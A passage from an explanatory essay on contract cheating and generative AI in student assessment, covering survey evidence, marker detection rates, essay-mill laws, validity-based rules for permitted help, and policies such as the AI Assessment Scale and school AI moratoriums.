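| 71 survey samples from 1978 to 2016, with 54,514 students | Paying for an assignment, though some questions also covered free ones | 3.5% |
| The samples from 2014 onwards | The same | 15.7% |
| Bretag and colleagues, 14,086 Australian students in 2016 | Any of five kinds of cheating, including help in exams | 5.8% |
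| The same survey | Obtaining an assignment to submit | 2.2% |
| Curtis and colleagues, 4,098 Australian students | Buying an assignment and submitting it | 7.9% |
| The same survey | Submitting ready-made work from a file-sharing site | 11.4% |

Much of the variation in survey results comes from the questions asked. *Contract cheating* (Bretag, Harper and colleagues, 2018) surveyed students at eight Australian universities, and its figure of 5.8% includes anyone who had given or received unauthorised help in an exam, even with a single question. Of the 13,462 students who answered the question about assignments, 301 had obtained one to submit. Only 196 of them, about 1.5% of those who answered, said they had submitted it, and 38, about 0.3%, said money had changed hands. The help usually came from other students, friends and family.

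Surveys also miss people. Only 4.4% of the students at those eight universities took part, and someone who has bought an essay has good reason to ignore an email about cheating. The older surveys had similar weaknesses, and more than half of the published reports didn't mention promising students anonymity. The high figure from 2014 onwards may reflect a change in where surveys were done rather than a surge in cheating. Researchers had begun to run more surveys in countries outside North America, where the rates may always have been higher.

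Even students who do answer may lie. Curtis, McNeill and colleagues (2022), in *Moving beyond self-reports to estimate the prevalence of commercial contract cheating*, tried to measure how many. Each student first chose a charity to which the researchers would donate (Curtis, 2021, *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating*). The researchers told half the students that the charity would get more if their answers were more truthful. They scored truthfulness with a method called a Bayesian truth serum, which gives credit for answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. In this half, 2.46 times as many students admitted to submitting bought work as in the other half.

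The researchers also asked every student to guess how many others cheated and how many of those would admit it. If, to use invented figures, 3% of students admit to buying an essay and students believe that only a third of buyers would admit it, the implied true rate is about 9%. Curtis and colleagues combined estimates of this kind to reach their 7.9%. The result depends partly on guesswork, and students who have read about cheating scandals may guess too high. The increase in admissions doesn't depend on the guesses, so it is stronger evidence that ordinary surveys undercount.

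Curtis estimates that universities fail to catch more than 95% of students who pay others to do their work. Curtis also reports that in the MyMaster scandal, one of Australia's best-known cases of essay-buying, the students involved made up less than 0.2% of enrolment even at the worst-affected universities.

Students may not regard bought essays as the main problem. Nearly 5,000 students commented at the end of the Bretag survey, and Harper and Prentice (2024), in *'We' share but 'They' cheat*, found that many of them thought the focus on contract cheating was misdirected and pointed to other kinds of cheating. Far more students had passed a completed assignment to someone else (27%) or bought, sold or traded notes (15%) than had bought essays. The survey didn't ask whether the assignments were meant as models or for copying, so Bretag and colleagues classed both activities as "sharing".

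Of the students who had cheated in one of the five ways, 92% agreed that obtaining an assignment to submit was wrong, compared with 98% of the rest. Most of the buyers would therefore have learned nothing new from a clearer rule against bought essays. About half of each group thought trading notes was wrong. Students who obtained assignments were more likely than others to be dissatisfied with the teaching they received and to see plenty of opportunities to cheat.

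### Can markers recognise bought work?

Essay sellers often advertise their work as "plagiarism-free", and software that looks for copied passages will usually find nothing in an essay written to order, so detection depends on the marker's judgement. When Lines had markers grade 26 bought essays without telling them that anything was wrong, they suspected none of them.

Markers are better at spotting bought essays when they know what to look for. At Deakin University in Australia, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith paid seven experienced markers to grade 20 psychology assignments, six of which the researchers had bought from essay websites. The markers caught 62% of the bought work and wrongly suspected 4% of the genuine work.

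The same researchers ran a larger test for *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018). Fifteen markers from four subjects each judged 20 assignments from their own subject, attended a three-hour workshop, and then judged 20 more. According to Deakin University's *Don't believe Good Morning America*, they caught 58% of the bought work before the workshop and 82% afterwards, while false alarms on genuine work fell from 17% to 13%. The same people did both rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

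Those false alarms matter more in an ordinary class, where bought essays are much rarer than in the experiment. Suppose a department receives 200 essays and 16 of them (8%, close to the estimate by Curtis and colleagues) are bought. Markers who performed as the Deakin group did after training would catch about 13 of the 16, but would also suspect about 24 students who had written their own essays. Without training, they would catch about 9 and wrongly suspect about 31.

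A trained marker's suspicion is therefore a fair reason to talk to a student about her essay, but a poor reason to punish her. Such suspicion would be least reliable for students who write very differently from how they speak, and a proofreader can create that difference. If someone like Jackie proofread the Corn Laws essay, a tutor who had heard the student speak in seminars might well think the student had bought it.

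### Laws against selling essays

Because universities could prove so few cases, several governments passed laws against the sellers. None of the four laws below makes it a crime for a student to buy an essay.

| Country | What the law forbids | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand (2011) | Providing or advertising a cheating service, with the intention of giving a student an unfair advantage | A fine of NZ$10,000 |
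| Ireland (2019) | Providing or advertising a cheating service | Five years in prison and a fine of €100,000 |
| Australia (2020) | Providing or advertising a cheating service commercially | Two years in prison and a large fine |
| England (2022) | Providing, arranging or advertising such a service commercially | A fine |

New Zealand's maximum fine was small compared with what essay sellers could earn. In a case against Assignments4U, the court heard that the firm had taken about NZ$1.1 million over five years. At that rate, it would have earned the maximum fine for one offence in less than three weeks. Prosecutions have been rare, partly because many sellers operate from other countries and can reopen under a new name. England seems to have had none in the first few years of its law.

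Australia's higher education regulator focused on getting websites blocked. It won its first court order against an essay-selling site in 2021, and in August 2022 internet providers blocked 40 of the most visited ones. Blocking a site doesn't require arresting a seller abroad, but students can get round the block with a VPN, and the seller can move to a new address. Curtis, writing a year after the Australian law passed, thought it had done little to make these services less appealing to students.

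Universities had tried to write lists, but the Australian and English governments resorted to general standards. The Australian law covers work that makes up all or a "substantial part" of a task the student has to do personally. In England, the test is whether one could reasonably consider that the student had completed the assignment herself. Under either law, someone who corrects her grammar is safe and someone who writes her essay is not, but a court would have to decide about an editor who rewrote most of her sentences.

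### The essay trade after ChatGPT

A student who wants a ghostwritten essay no longer has to pay for one or wait for it. Ghostwriters in Kenya, where many English-language essays came from, told reporters in 2023 that orders were falling. Chegg, an American homework-help company, lost almost half its market value in a day in May 2023 after it said that ChatGPT was hurting its growth. In October 2025 it announced that it would cut 45% of its staff, and blamed AI and a drop in visitors from Google. Chegg mostly sold worked answers, not commissioned essays, so its decline is only indirect evidence about essay sellers. There is little good data on how many essay sellers have closed or how many now use AI themselves.

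More students probably now submit text they did not write. In the British poll of December 2025, 12% of undergraduates said they had included AI text directly in assessed work, compared with the 2.2% in Bretag's survey who had obtained an assignment to submit. The two questions are not equivalent, because some of the British students may have had permission or used only a sentence or two.

Laws against essay sellers are of little use against chatbots. A government can block a website that exists to sell essays, but it is unlikely to block a general chatbot that also writes emails and computer code. Universities have had to extend their own rules. Swansea's definition of contract cheating now covers students who commission work from "systems" as well as from businesses and individuals.

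Investigators also have less evidence when a student uses a chatbot instead of buying an essay. A purchase involves another person and may leave a payment, messages, or customer records that a journalist obtains from the seller. A chatbot conversation may leave a record in the student's own account, which a university normally has no right to search. Universities therefore rely more on the marker's suspicion or an AI detector, and on any drafts the student can show.

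The old disagreement about editing has also returned, and it now affects nearly every student. The student who wrote the Corn Laws essay can paste a page into Copilot and, within seconds, get the kind of rewriting that Jackie did by hand. Under Huddersfield's policy, software may suggest a new version of an individual sentence but may not rewrite a paragraph. She arguably keeps to the rule if she accepts new versions of ten sentences one at a time, but she breaks it if she asks for the whole paragraph at once, even though the text she submits could be the same.

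## Deciding which help a piece of work can allow

Huddersfield's limit of one sentence at a time is hard to defend because it has little to do with an essay's purpose. A history tutor, for example, wants to know whether the student can argue from evidence. Assessment researchers have proposed a test based on the purpose of the work, which rules out help that does what the writer has to show they can do.

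### Validity

In assessment, validity means roughly that a result supports the conclusion people draw from it. A mark of 65 for the Corn Laws essay suggests that the student can build a historical argument fairly well. If a chatbot supplied the argument, the mark does not support that conclusion. Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024), in *Validity matters more than cheating*, call a submission valid if it represents the student's actual capability, and argue that AI use becomes unacceptable "when it threatens validity".

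They prefer this to asking whether AI use is cheating, because people don't agree on what cheating is. Universities often define it with a list of forbidden acts, but the lists vary. Some scholars include reading a condensed study guide instead of the set text, and a survey with a long enough list can find that more than 90% of students cheat. Other definitions say that cheating is breaking the rules against cheating, which is circular and doesn't help a lecturer who is still deciding the rules.

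To apply the validity test, the lecturer writes down which ability the mark should show. For each kind of help, she then asks whether a student without that ability could use the help to produce the same work. Copy-editing won't supply an argument the student lacks, but an outline might. In its *Guidelines for allowing student GenAI use in assessment*, the University of Melbourne similarly tells course coordinators to let each task's learning goals guide how much AI they permit.

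Strict rules can damage validity too. Dawson and colleagues point out that an assessment that shuts some students out gives a false picture of what they can do, and that students told that discussing their work is cheating may stop asking for feedback. They treat validity as a claim that someone has to argue for, with trade-offs. UNSW's *Valid assessment is a plausible argument not an absolute* traces this view to the measurement theorists Messick and Kane, who tied validity to how people interpret a result. An essay can therefore be good evidence that a student understands the Corn Laws but poor evidence that she writes good English.

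Dawson and colleagues also think universities should avoid rules that students will probably break, because markers then judge the work on the false assumption that everyone obeyed. They consider an assessment "not particularly useful" if an important mark depends on students not using AI at home. On this view, a tutor can't make a take-home essay valid just by banning AI outlines. She would also need to watch students do some of the work or question them about it.

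The test suits universities better than journals, because a mark certifies a student's ability. Few readers of a paper care whether the author could have written the abstract unaided. They need the findings to be sound and, as the ICMJE requires, someone to take responsibility for them.

### Other reasons for drawing a line

Readers may object to AI text even when nobody is grading the writer. CNN's *The anti-AI writing police are everywhere. What are they looking for?* (2026) describes a run of scandals over literary prizes. In October, less than a week after a short story won the Caine Prize for African Writing, The Atlantic declared that the story's narrator "has all the personality of a chatbot". This judgement of style doesn't establish how the author wrote the story, but it suggests that readers care who chose the words. In *Czart zwany chatem, czyli ile jest warte pisanie z pomocą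 AI*, Jemielniak (2026) complains that critics of academics who used AI that year rarely asked whether the texts were any good.

Plagiarism often raises problems of both honesty and validity. Paulson (2026), in *Plagiarism in the age of AI*, describes a Cambridge student who was assigned a literature review and pasted in paragraphs from the papers under review. Paulson objects that the student "didn't do his assignment" and learned nothing from the papers. Quotation marks would have fixed the dishonesty, but they wouldn't have answered either objection.

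Fairness between students is a more disputed reason for limiting help. Dawson and colleagues cite Bouville's argument that cheating gives an unfair advantage only if education is a race. When markers grade against fixed standards, one student's undeserved first does not lower anyone else's mark. Dawson and colleagues concede that incompetent graduates devalue the degree for everyone. Students also use their grades to compete for scholarships and jobs, so Bouville seems to dismiss the unfairness too quickly.

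Students also have unequal access to AI tools. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop about assessment in computing, mentions students using paid tools that their classmates don't have, and resentment among those who follow the rules. HKU Common Core's *False Positives and Real Anxiety* (2025) describes a study that interviewed 58 students and 12 teachers and found the same worry about ChatGPT's paid version. The study also found that one class banned Grammarly while AI-written essays went undetected in another. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) argues that incoherent policies consistently punish the most conscientious students, and reports that women are far less likely than men to use AI for assessed work. Giving every student the same tool would equalize access, but it wouldn't help students who avoid AI because they can't tell what the rules permit.

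Others would draw the line where help stops students from learning. In 2026 Berkeley's law school banned AI for "conceptualizing, outlining, drafting, revising, translating, or editing" any work submitted for credit, to protect the slow work through which students learn to reason. The blogger ruth, in *Berkeley Law's New AI Policy*, shares the school's worry but thinks a blanket ban is clear because it ignores how students already use AI.

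Bouville objects to the learning argument because part-time jobs and hobbies also take time from study, and nobody punishes those. But when a student has spent the week working in a bar, she hands in a weaker essay, and her tutor can see that something is wrong. With a chatbot, she can hand in a good essay without her tutor noticing what she hasn't learned.

The evidence on learning differs by the kind of help. *AI Misuse in Education Is a Measurement Problem* (2026) cites experiments in which students who had relied heavily on AI did worse than a control group once they lost access to it, much as O'Neill found with Google Translate. But *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains when instructors set up the AI themselves. About three-quarters of those instructors described good experiences, though one repeatedly rewrote the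 prompt because the AI kept answering the discussion questions for students. A ban on all AI would have prevented those gains, so the learning argument supports limits on particular uses more than a total ban.

Some lecturers worry more about preparing students for jobs where AI is normal. Briefly's *AI has turned college exams into a 'wicked problem'* summarises interviews with 20 course leaders at an Australian university in late 2024. Some saw AI as a professional tool that students must master, and others as a form of fraud. The validity test can accommodate both views. If a course promises employers that its graduates can use AI well, some assessed work has to show them using it, and banning AI from that work would be invalid. Dawson and colleagues want students to get this preparation and also do some assessments without AI.

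The last reason is the burden on whoever reads the work. Jha and Atif (2026), in *GenAI has turned teachers into auditors*, write that policing AI use adds to teachers' workload and takes an emotional toll. Reviewers for journals and conferences face a similar problem, because an author can generate a page in seconds but checking it takes as long as before. If each of 30 essays has 20 references from a chatbot, and it takes five minutes to confirm that a source exists and supports the claim, the tutor would need 50 hours to check them all. This objection applies even when the student has disclosed everything, but not if she has checked the references herself and the tutor can rely on that.

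The reasons give different answers for two kinds of help with the Corn Laws essay:

| Reason for the limit | Translating her own Spanish paragraphs | Asking for an outline before she has read anything |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Allowed, unless the course assesses English | Forbidden |
| Honesty to readers | Allowed if she says so | Allowed if she says so |
| Fairness | Allowed if every student can get the same tool | Allowed if every student can get the same tool |
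| Learning | Allowed, though she gets less practice in English | Forbidden |
| Practice for jobs | Encouraged | Allowed if she learns to judge the outline |
| Cost of checking | Allowed if she has checked the meaning | Allowed if she has checked the claims |

Honesty and validity conflict most clearly over AI help with the outline, which would be honest if disclosed in a footnote. For a graded essay, validity should probably take priority, because employers and other universities rely on the grade and never see the footnote. In ungraded practice, nobody relies on the result, so validity matters much less and the decision should rest on the learning argument. A journal has more reason to care about honesty and the effort of checking.

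### Where lecturers draw the line

Many universities leave the decision to lecturers. Texas Tech University's *Generative AI in Teaching & Learning* (2026) lets them permit, partly permit or forbid AI, and makes them responsible for explaining how it helps or hinders what the course is meant to teach.

Chirikov (2026), in *How Instructors Regulate AI in College*, studied what lecturers wrote in 31,692 syllabi that a large public university in Texas had published between 2021 and 2025. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026), Chirikov used a language model to classify the policies, a job that would have taken people about 3,000 hours. The answers varied widely by task:

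| Task that the policy mentions | Policies that ban AI for it |
|---|---|
| Drafting or revising | 79% |
| Reasoning and problem-solving | 65% |
| Coding and technical work | 20% |
| Editing or proofreading | 17% |

This is roughly what the validity test would predict for courses that assess ideas. Lecturers mostly forbid students to compose or reason with AI but let them use it to tidy the result. The low figure for coding makes sense because many courses use code only to analyse data. Lecturers are stricter where programming is the subject. Among the instructors interviewed for *Editrail* (2026), eight banned AI entirely in introductory programming courses and twelve allowed it with conditions, while none reported a ban in advanced courses. Most explained that students should learn to solve problems on their own before they turn to AI.

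Each percentage in the table covers only the policies that mention the task, so a lecturer who writes only "no AI" may not appear in any row. Lecturers who ban AI in general are most likely to mention proofreading when they want to make an exception for it, so 17% probably understates how many object to AI proofreading.

The university's policies have become more permissive since the first reaction to ChatGPT, except in the arts and humanities. Among course materials that discussed AI, the share that raised academic integrity fell from 63% in spring 2023 to 49% in autumn 2025. The share that called for students to attribute their AI use rose from 1% to 29%. Only 11% described AI as a learning tool, up from almost none. Chirikov told Times Higher Education that outright bans "tend not to persist, possibly because they are hard to enforce".

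All of this comes from one university, and a syllabus records what a lecturer announced, which may differ from what she enforces. A language model may also have misread some policies. Policies look stricter in Riley's *The AI Policy Patchwork*, a rougher count based on 2,719 syllabi collected by the student-app company DormWay. Almost four in five of the syllabi that address AI either forbid it or require prior permission. The gap between the two counts is smaller than it looks, because a policy that requires permission in general but allows proofreading could count as restrictive in Riley's figures and permissive in Chirikov's row for proofreading.

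A lecturer's own use of AI may also influence the rule she sets. In a survey of 24 course coordinators at Delft in the Netherlands, *The Impact of AI on Educational Assessment* (2025) found that many encouraged students to correct their English with AI, while fewer encouraged students to brainstorm with it. Coordinators who used AI more themselves also tended to want students to use it more. The sample is small, so this is only suggestive, but it gives departments a reason to ask lecturers to justify a rule by what the assignment assesses.

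### What the line is like for students and teachers

Corbin, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Where's the line?*, interviewed 19 students and 12 staff at a large Australian university about acceptable AI use in assessment. They sorted the answers into themes using a theory of how people draw social boundaries. Both students and staff spoke of "drawing a line" without prompting. The paper's full title includes the complaint "It's an absurd line".

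The students had often worked out their own ethical rules, which could be complicated and differed from person to person. Teachers described professional uncertainty and the heavy emotional burden of trying to understand what was appropriate and then explain it to their students. The interviews were few and all from one university, so they can't show how common these views are.

Future Campus' *Students work out their own AI ethics* (2025) describes a larger study with similar results, in which Bearman and colleagues talked to 79 students in 20 online focus groups. Almost all had thought hard about how far to trust AI and what sort of relationship with it was appropriate, and they felt that doing the right thing was partly up to them, whatever the rules said. The students had volunteered, so they may well have been more scrupulous than most.

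Students can be confident about the rules and still disagree about them. *From caution to adoption* cites an American survey in which 87% of students said they knew when to use AI, but only 41% said they knew from a syllabus and another 35% from class discussion. Some of the rest presumably relied on their own rules.

Corbin and colleagues want policies to consider more than whether to permit or prohibit AI. They ask whether a rule is feasible to enforce, whether it preserves authentic learning, and how it affects the wellbeing of students and teachers. The first two considerations overlap with the arguments of Dawson, who worked on both papers. Wellbeing is new, and it can count against a rule that is otherwise sensible. For example, a tutor might allow AI feedback on arguments but forbid AI suggestions for arguments. The distinction is valid, but a nervous student might spend an evening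 wondering whether "you could say more about Ireland" was feedback or a suggestion. A simpler rule may be better for her, even if it is slightly wrong.

### Second-language writers

Limits on language help do not affect all students equally. Suppose two students each have 20 hours for the Corn Laws essay and understand the history equally well. One grew up speaking English and spends four hours on wording, which leaves 16 for the history. The other, a Spanish speaker, spends ten hours on wording and has ten left. If the essay is meant to test only their understanding of history, a ban on language help makes the Spanish speaker's mark less valid, because part of the difference between the two marks comes from their English.

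So under the validity test, which people usually invoke to restrict AI, a tutor may also have to allow it. In Deakin University's *AI and university*, Corbin says that AI helps students overcome language barriers and could "level the playing field" for those who struggle with academic prose, but also worries about "intellectual atrophy". In *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, Çelik (2026) objects to rules that sort every use into permitted or cheating, because for second-language writers AI use is a question of learning. University policies do not settle the matter. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) compared Australian policies and found that disclosed language rewriting was one of the two cases on which they differed most.

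The argument fails where the language is what the course assesses. Andrews (2026), in *The Perceived Boundaries of Acceptable AI Use in EFL Writing*, asked 280 students and 32 teachers in the English department of a Japanese university to rate uses of AI in writing tasks from 1 (completely acceptable) to 4 (completely unacceptable). These are some of the average ratings:

| Use of AI | Teachers | Students |
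|---|---|---|
| Finding errors that the student then corrects | 1.41 | 1.65 |
| Rephrasing the student's own sentences to sound more natural | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Closely following an AI outline | 2.94 | 2.52 |
| Translating a text the student wrote in Japanese | 3.69 | 2.76 |
| Pasting in AI text unchanged | 3.88 | 3.60 |

The teachers thought translation was nearly as bad as pasting in a chatbot's answer, even though every idea in a translated essay is the student's. The validity test implies the same for a course where students learn English by writing it. Students were much more tolerant of translation, and the gap between them and the teachers was wider than for any of the other 10 uses. Rephrasing also does work that a language course exists to teach, but the teachers were less consistent about it, and their average rating fell near the middle of the scale. They all taught in one department,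 so other language teachers may see it differently.

History courses fall somewhere in between. A university that teaches in English can reasonably want its graduates to write decent English whatever they studied, but it should make the requirement explicit. It could give 10 marks out of 100 for language, or test English once under supervision and allow language help everywhere else. With separate marks, a student who used translation software would lose only those 10, much as GCSE candidates who use a spellchecker lose the spelling marks.

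Translation can also change the student's historical claim. If she writes in Spanish that Peel "llevaba años dudando" about the tariffs, she means that he had been having doubts for years. A program that translates this as "had long since abandoned" the tariffs makes her claim stronger, and she needs enough English to notice. If she keeps the Spanish draft, she can at least show the tutor what she meant.

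### Eight kinds of help in three assignments

Imagine that the same student also takes an English course and a physics course. For English she has to write 500 words on whether her town should ban cars, with marks for grammar, vocabulary and organisation. For physics she has to time a pendulum, estimate the strength of gravity and explain any error in a lab report. The validity test gives roughly these answers:

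| Help | English essay | History essay | Lab report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Only if spelling carries no marks | Yes | Yes |
| Copy-editing | No, but software may point out errors | Yes | Yes |
| Line editing | No | Yes, if she checks the meaning | Yes, if she checks the meaning |
| Translation | No | Yes, if she checks the meaning | Yes, if she checks the meaning |
| Source search | Yes | Only if finding evidence is not part of the task | Yes |
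| Outline and feedback | Ideas and comments, but no outline | Comments on her draft, but no outline of the argument | Standard headings, but no explanation of her results |
| One drafted paragraph | No | Background only | Theory or apparatus only |
| Whole draft | No | No | No |

Help with language is forbidden in the English essay but harmless in the other two, and the reverse is true of help with ideas. A chatbot can give her five reasons for banning cars without doing much damage to the English essay, since the marker wants to see how she expresses them. In the history essay, one good reason for Peel's change of mind could be most of what the tutor is looking for.

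Whether a student can use a chatbot to find sources depends on how the tutor sets the task. If the tutor hands out a reading list, using a chatbot to find one more parliamentary speech saves some time in the library. If part of the mark is for finding evidence, the student should do the search without it.

For the lab report, suppose the student measures a string of 1.00 metre and times a full swing at 2.03 seconds. The formula g = 4π²L/T² gives 9.58 metres per second squared, and she has to explain why this differs from the accepted value of about 9.81. If she measured only the string and left out the 2 centimetres from its end to the centre of the weight, the length should have been 1.02 metres, which gives 9.77. A chatbot that suggests this mistake, even in a single sentence of feedback, has done the part the marker wanted to see from her. Drafting a paragraph on how a pendulum works would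 not replace any important part of her work.

Even the last row could change. If the physics instructor watches the student take the measurements, asks her at the bench why the result is low, and gives all the marks for that, the instructor no longer needs the written report to assess her. She could then let a chatbot write all of it from her figures.

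## Choosing between a ban, a scale of levels and a duty to disclose

A tutor who has decided what help to allow on an essay still has to turn that decision into a rule. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, coded 55 policy documents, most of them from universities and about ten from publishers. Only four banned AI by default. Another 24 permitted it within limits, 14 left the decision to staff, four expected people to use it, three relied on disclosure, and six had no clear default. Ansari chose the documents for variety and nearly half are British, so the counts describe only this sample. Some American schools have recently moved towards bans.

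### A general ban

Restrictions on students' use of generative AI in the two largest US school districts became public on September 2, 2026. New York City announced a one-year moratorium for students up to eighth grade (about age 13). It affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high-school students can take part in supervised pilots, such as 15 minutes a week with a program for practising close reading. The city makes exceptions for students with disabilities, English learners and students on career courses.

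The Los Angeles school district restricted student AI use in every grade. Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that senior administrators had acted on their own authority and that school board members learned of the moratorium at a committee meeting. The district confirmed the moratorium to K-12 Dive by email. The web page for that meeting, the LAUSD Board of Education's *Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee* (2026), lists an agenda and presentations but doesn't state the rule.

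Neither ban fully covers work done at home. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* bars "software that uses student-facing generative AI" in the lower grades, which limits what schools give to children. It has no rule about a twelve-year-old who asks a chatbot for a book report at home. Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* reports that filtering software in Los Angeles blocks AI sites on district laptops and tablets for about 378,000 students. The block also works on a student's own computer if she signs in to her district account. If she doesn't, neither the software nor any district policy stops her from using AI for schoolwork, so her teacher still needs a rule for homework.

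The case for these bans rests mostly on learning. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026), Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle-school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. There is better evidence on older students. Ansari describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Türkiye. Unguided access to GPT-4 raised students' practice scores by 48%, but they then scored about 17% lower than the control group in an exam without it. A version with safeguards raised practice scores even more, without the later drop. These results are a reason to keep ordinary chatbots out of lessons, but they also give some support to New York's high-school pilots over the complete block in Los Angeles.

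Schools also struggle to decide what a ban covers. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford, says generative AI is now hard to separate from predictive text, translation programs and presentation software. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summary that Google puts above its search results, though they can hardly avoid reading it. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for caution, called it "a lazy argument" to conclude that schools shouldn't try to restrict AI. Clancy thinks restrictions can make companies remove the worst features from their products, which is plausible when the customer is a district with hundreds of thousands of students.

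Both districts had blocked ChatGPT before, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York a month later, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). By the following August, New York's chancellor had embraced the chatbot and Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy.

A university can filter even less, because its students own their computers. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Extension School Instructors Navigate AI in the Classroom Amid Decentralized Policies* (2026) describes a writing programme that bans AI at every stage, from brainstorming to editing. The ban suits these courses because they teach students to develop, structure and edit their own text. But most of the Extension School's courses are online, where instructors rely largely on students' honesty. The same ban on the Corn Laws essay would also forbid help with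 English that the history tutor has no reason to refuse.

### Permission from the teacher

Under a permission-gated rule, students may not use AI unless a named person or the assignment allows it. Under a model policy from the California Department of Education, for example, the district must authorise any AI that students use, and teachers then decide when and how students may use it in each assignment. For the Corn Laws essay, the tutor might write: "You may use AI to correct grammar and to translate your own sentences. Ask me before using it for anything else."

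The rule lets a tutor follow the validity test closely, and she can change the rule without waiting for a committee. At the Extension School, Graeme Bird, who teaches quantitative reasoning, banned AI for years before colleagues suggested allowing it within limits. Students may now use it to explain confusing terms and generate practice problems. Bird told The Harvard Crimson, "I have no idea how many of them actually do use it though". He relies on a supervised final exam to check that students aren't "faking" it.

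A student taking five courses may have to keep track of five sets of rules, which may also change between assignments. An instructor who writes nothing leaves the default in force, perhaps without meaning to. A student can ask for permission, but may be refused while a classmate uses AI without asking. Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) opens with a plan to draft policy templates for instructors to adapt, while the university considers whether it also needs a common baseline. With templates, instructors wouldn't have to write a policy from scratch, and students would at least see familiar wording.

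### The AI Assessment Scale

A scale goes further and gives everyone the same set of labels. The best known is the AI Assessment Scale, which Mike Perkins, Leon Furze, Jasper Roe and Jason MacVaugh introduced in 2023. It has been translated into more than thirty languages, according to *Structuring Transparency* (2026), a paper on student declarations. The University of Stirling built the scale into every module on its learning platform from autumn 2025, according to its document *AI Assessment Scale*.

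The first version of the scale began with "No AI", then allowed help with ideas and structure at Level 2 and with editing at Level 3. At Level 4, AI completed parts of the task and the student evaluated them. At Level 5, as reproduced in the *Comprehensive AI Assessment Framework* (2024), the student used AI as a "co-pilot". This order suited some subjects badly. At Level 2, the history student could have had help outlining her argument but not correcting her grammar, although her essay can allow only the help with grammar.

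*The AI Assessment Scale Revisited* (Perkins, Roe and Furze, 2024) dropped the traffic-light colours and the suggestion of a hierarchy, and added a level called "AI Exploration". Version 2.1 of the scale, released in 2026, kept the names of the five levels but redefined them as kinds of task instead of degrees of permission, according to *AI Policy Frameworks and the AI Assessment Scale*, a guide for college teachers. The examples in the last column below are invented.

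| Level | The task in version 2.1 | A task on the Corn Laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Students work in a controlled setting that excludes AI | An essay written by hand in a supervised room |
| 2. AI Planning | Students plan, with or without AI, and the marker judges the plan | A research question, an outline and a list of evidence to look for |
| 3. AI Collaboration | AI may help with ideas, drafting and revision, but cannot meet the standard alone | An essay with notes on which AI suggestions the student rejected and why |
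| 4. Full AI | Neither AI nor a person could reach the goal alone in the time | A study of how hundreds of MPs voted, which the student directs and checks |
| 5. AI Exploration | Students use AI creatively, and may design the task with the teacher | A simulated debate of 1846, with a critique of its historical errors |

Level 1 changed the most. The previous version's instruction to students was "You must not use AI at any point during the assessment" (quoted in *AI Friction*, Beckwith, 2025). Version 2.1 requires an environment that keeps AI out, so a tutor can no longer apply Level 1 to a take-home essay.

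The ordinary take-home essay doesn't fit any of the five levels. To use Level 3, the tutor would have to set a question that AI could not answer well enough by itself, and it's hard to think of one about 1846 that a first-year student could manage. She could ask for material from a local archive or a reflection on last week's seminar. Ansari calls such requirements "friction" because they make an AI answer worse or harder to produce, but less so as the models improve.

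Level 3 can also bring back instructions that nobody can check. In an example from the guide, business communication students draft an email to a client, ask AI for feedback and revise the draft. They hand in both versions, some of the feedback and a note explaining which suggestions they accepted. They may not have AI write the email from scratch. But a student could generate the "original draft" with AI and have it write a convincing note about her revisions.

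The people who designed the scale tried it at British University Vietnam, and *The AI Assessment Scale Update and Pilot Study* (Furze, 2024) announced the resulting paper. After the university introduced the scale, it recorded fewer misconduct cases involving AI, and students engaged more with the technology. The first version of the paper also reported a 5.9% increase in student attainment and a 33.3% increase in module pass rates.

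The pilot had no control group. The university changed its policy and its assessments at the same time, and the paper cautions that the effect of the scale can't be isolated. The outcomes are also ambiguous. A university that permits something it used to punish will record fewer cases even if students behave exactly as before. Marks may have risen because students learned more or because AI improved their work. So the pilot is decent evidence that a university can introduce the scale without a rush of misconduct cases, but it can't show whether students kept to their levels.

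### Traffic lights

A traffic-light rule sorts uses of AI into three groups, usually green for allowed, amber for doubtful and red for forbidden. Oxford Brookes University's *Using AI in assignments* calls them "appropriate", "at risk" and "inappropriate". If the history student followed this table, she would get these answers:

| Help with the Corn Laws essay | Group at Oxford Brookes |
|---|---|
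| Correcting spelling, or checking the essay before she submits it | Appropriate |
| Getting started with planning or ideas | Appropriate |
| Generating part of the essay | At risk |
| Rewriting the essay at the final stage | At risk |
| Generating a reference list instead of doing research | Inappropriate |
| Submitting AI's answer with few or no changes | Inappropriate |

A student can understand this within a minute, and it lists some uses that a general instruction about honesty might leave unclear. But the same rule applies across the whole university, so it can't be adjusted to what each assignment tests. It classes help with ideas as appropriate, which suits the English essay about banning cars but not the history essay.

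The middle group causes more trouble because a student who sees "at risk" knows that something could go wrong but not whether she may do it. She might rewrite her last page with AI because the table doesn't forbid it, and her tutor might report her for doing so without explicit permission. Tutors can settle some of these cases in advance, since the table lists AI use with a tutor's guidance as appropriate, but the decision then depends mostly on the tutor's permission rather than on the table.

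New York City schools sorted AI uses by traffic-light color before they turned to a moratorium. In March 2026, *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model* (Gould, 2026) reported that the education department had given translation a green light, research a yellow one and assigning grades a red one. Less than six months later, the moratorium overrode much of this guidance for younger students. Teachers, whom the guidance also covered, may still use AI to plan lessons but not to grade.

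### A ceiling on AI text

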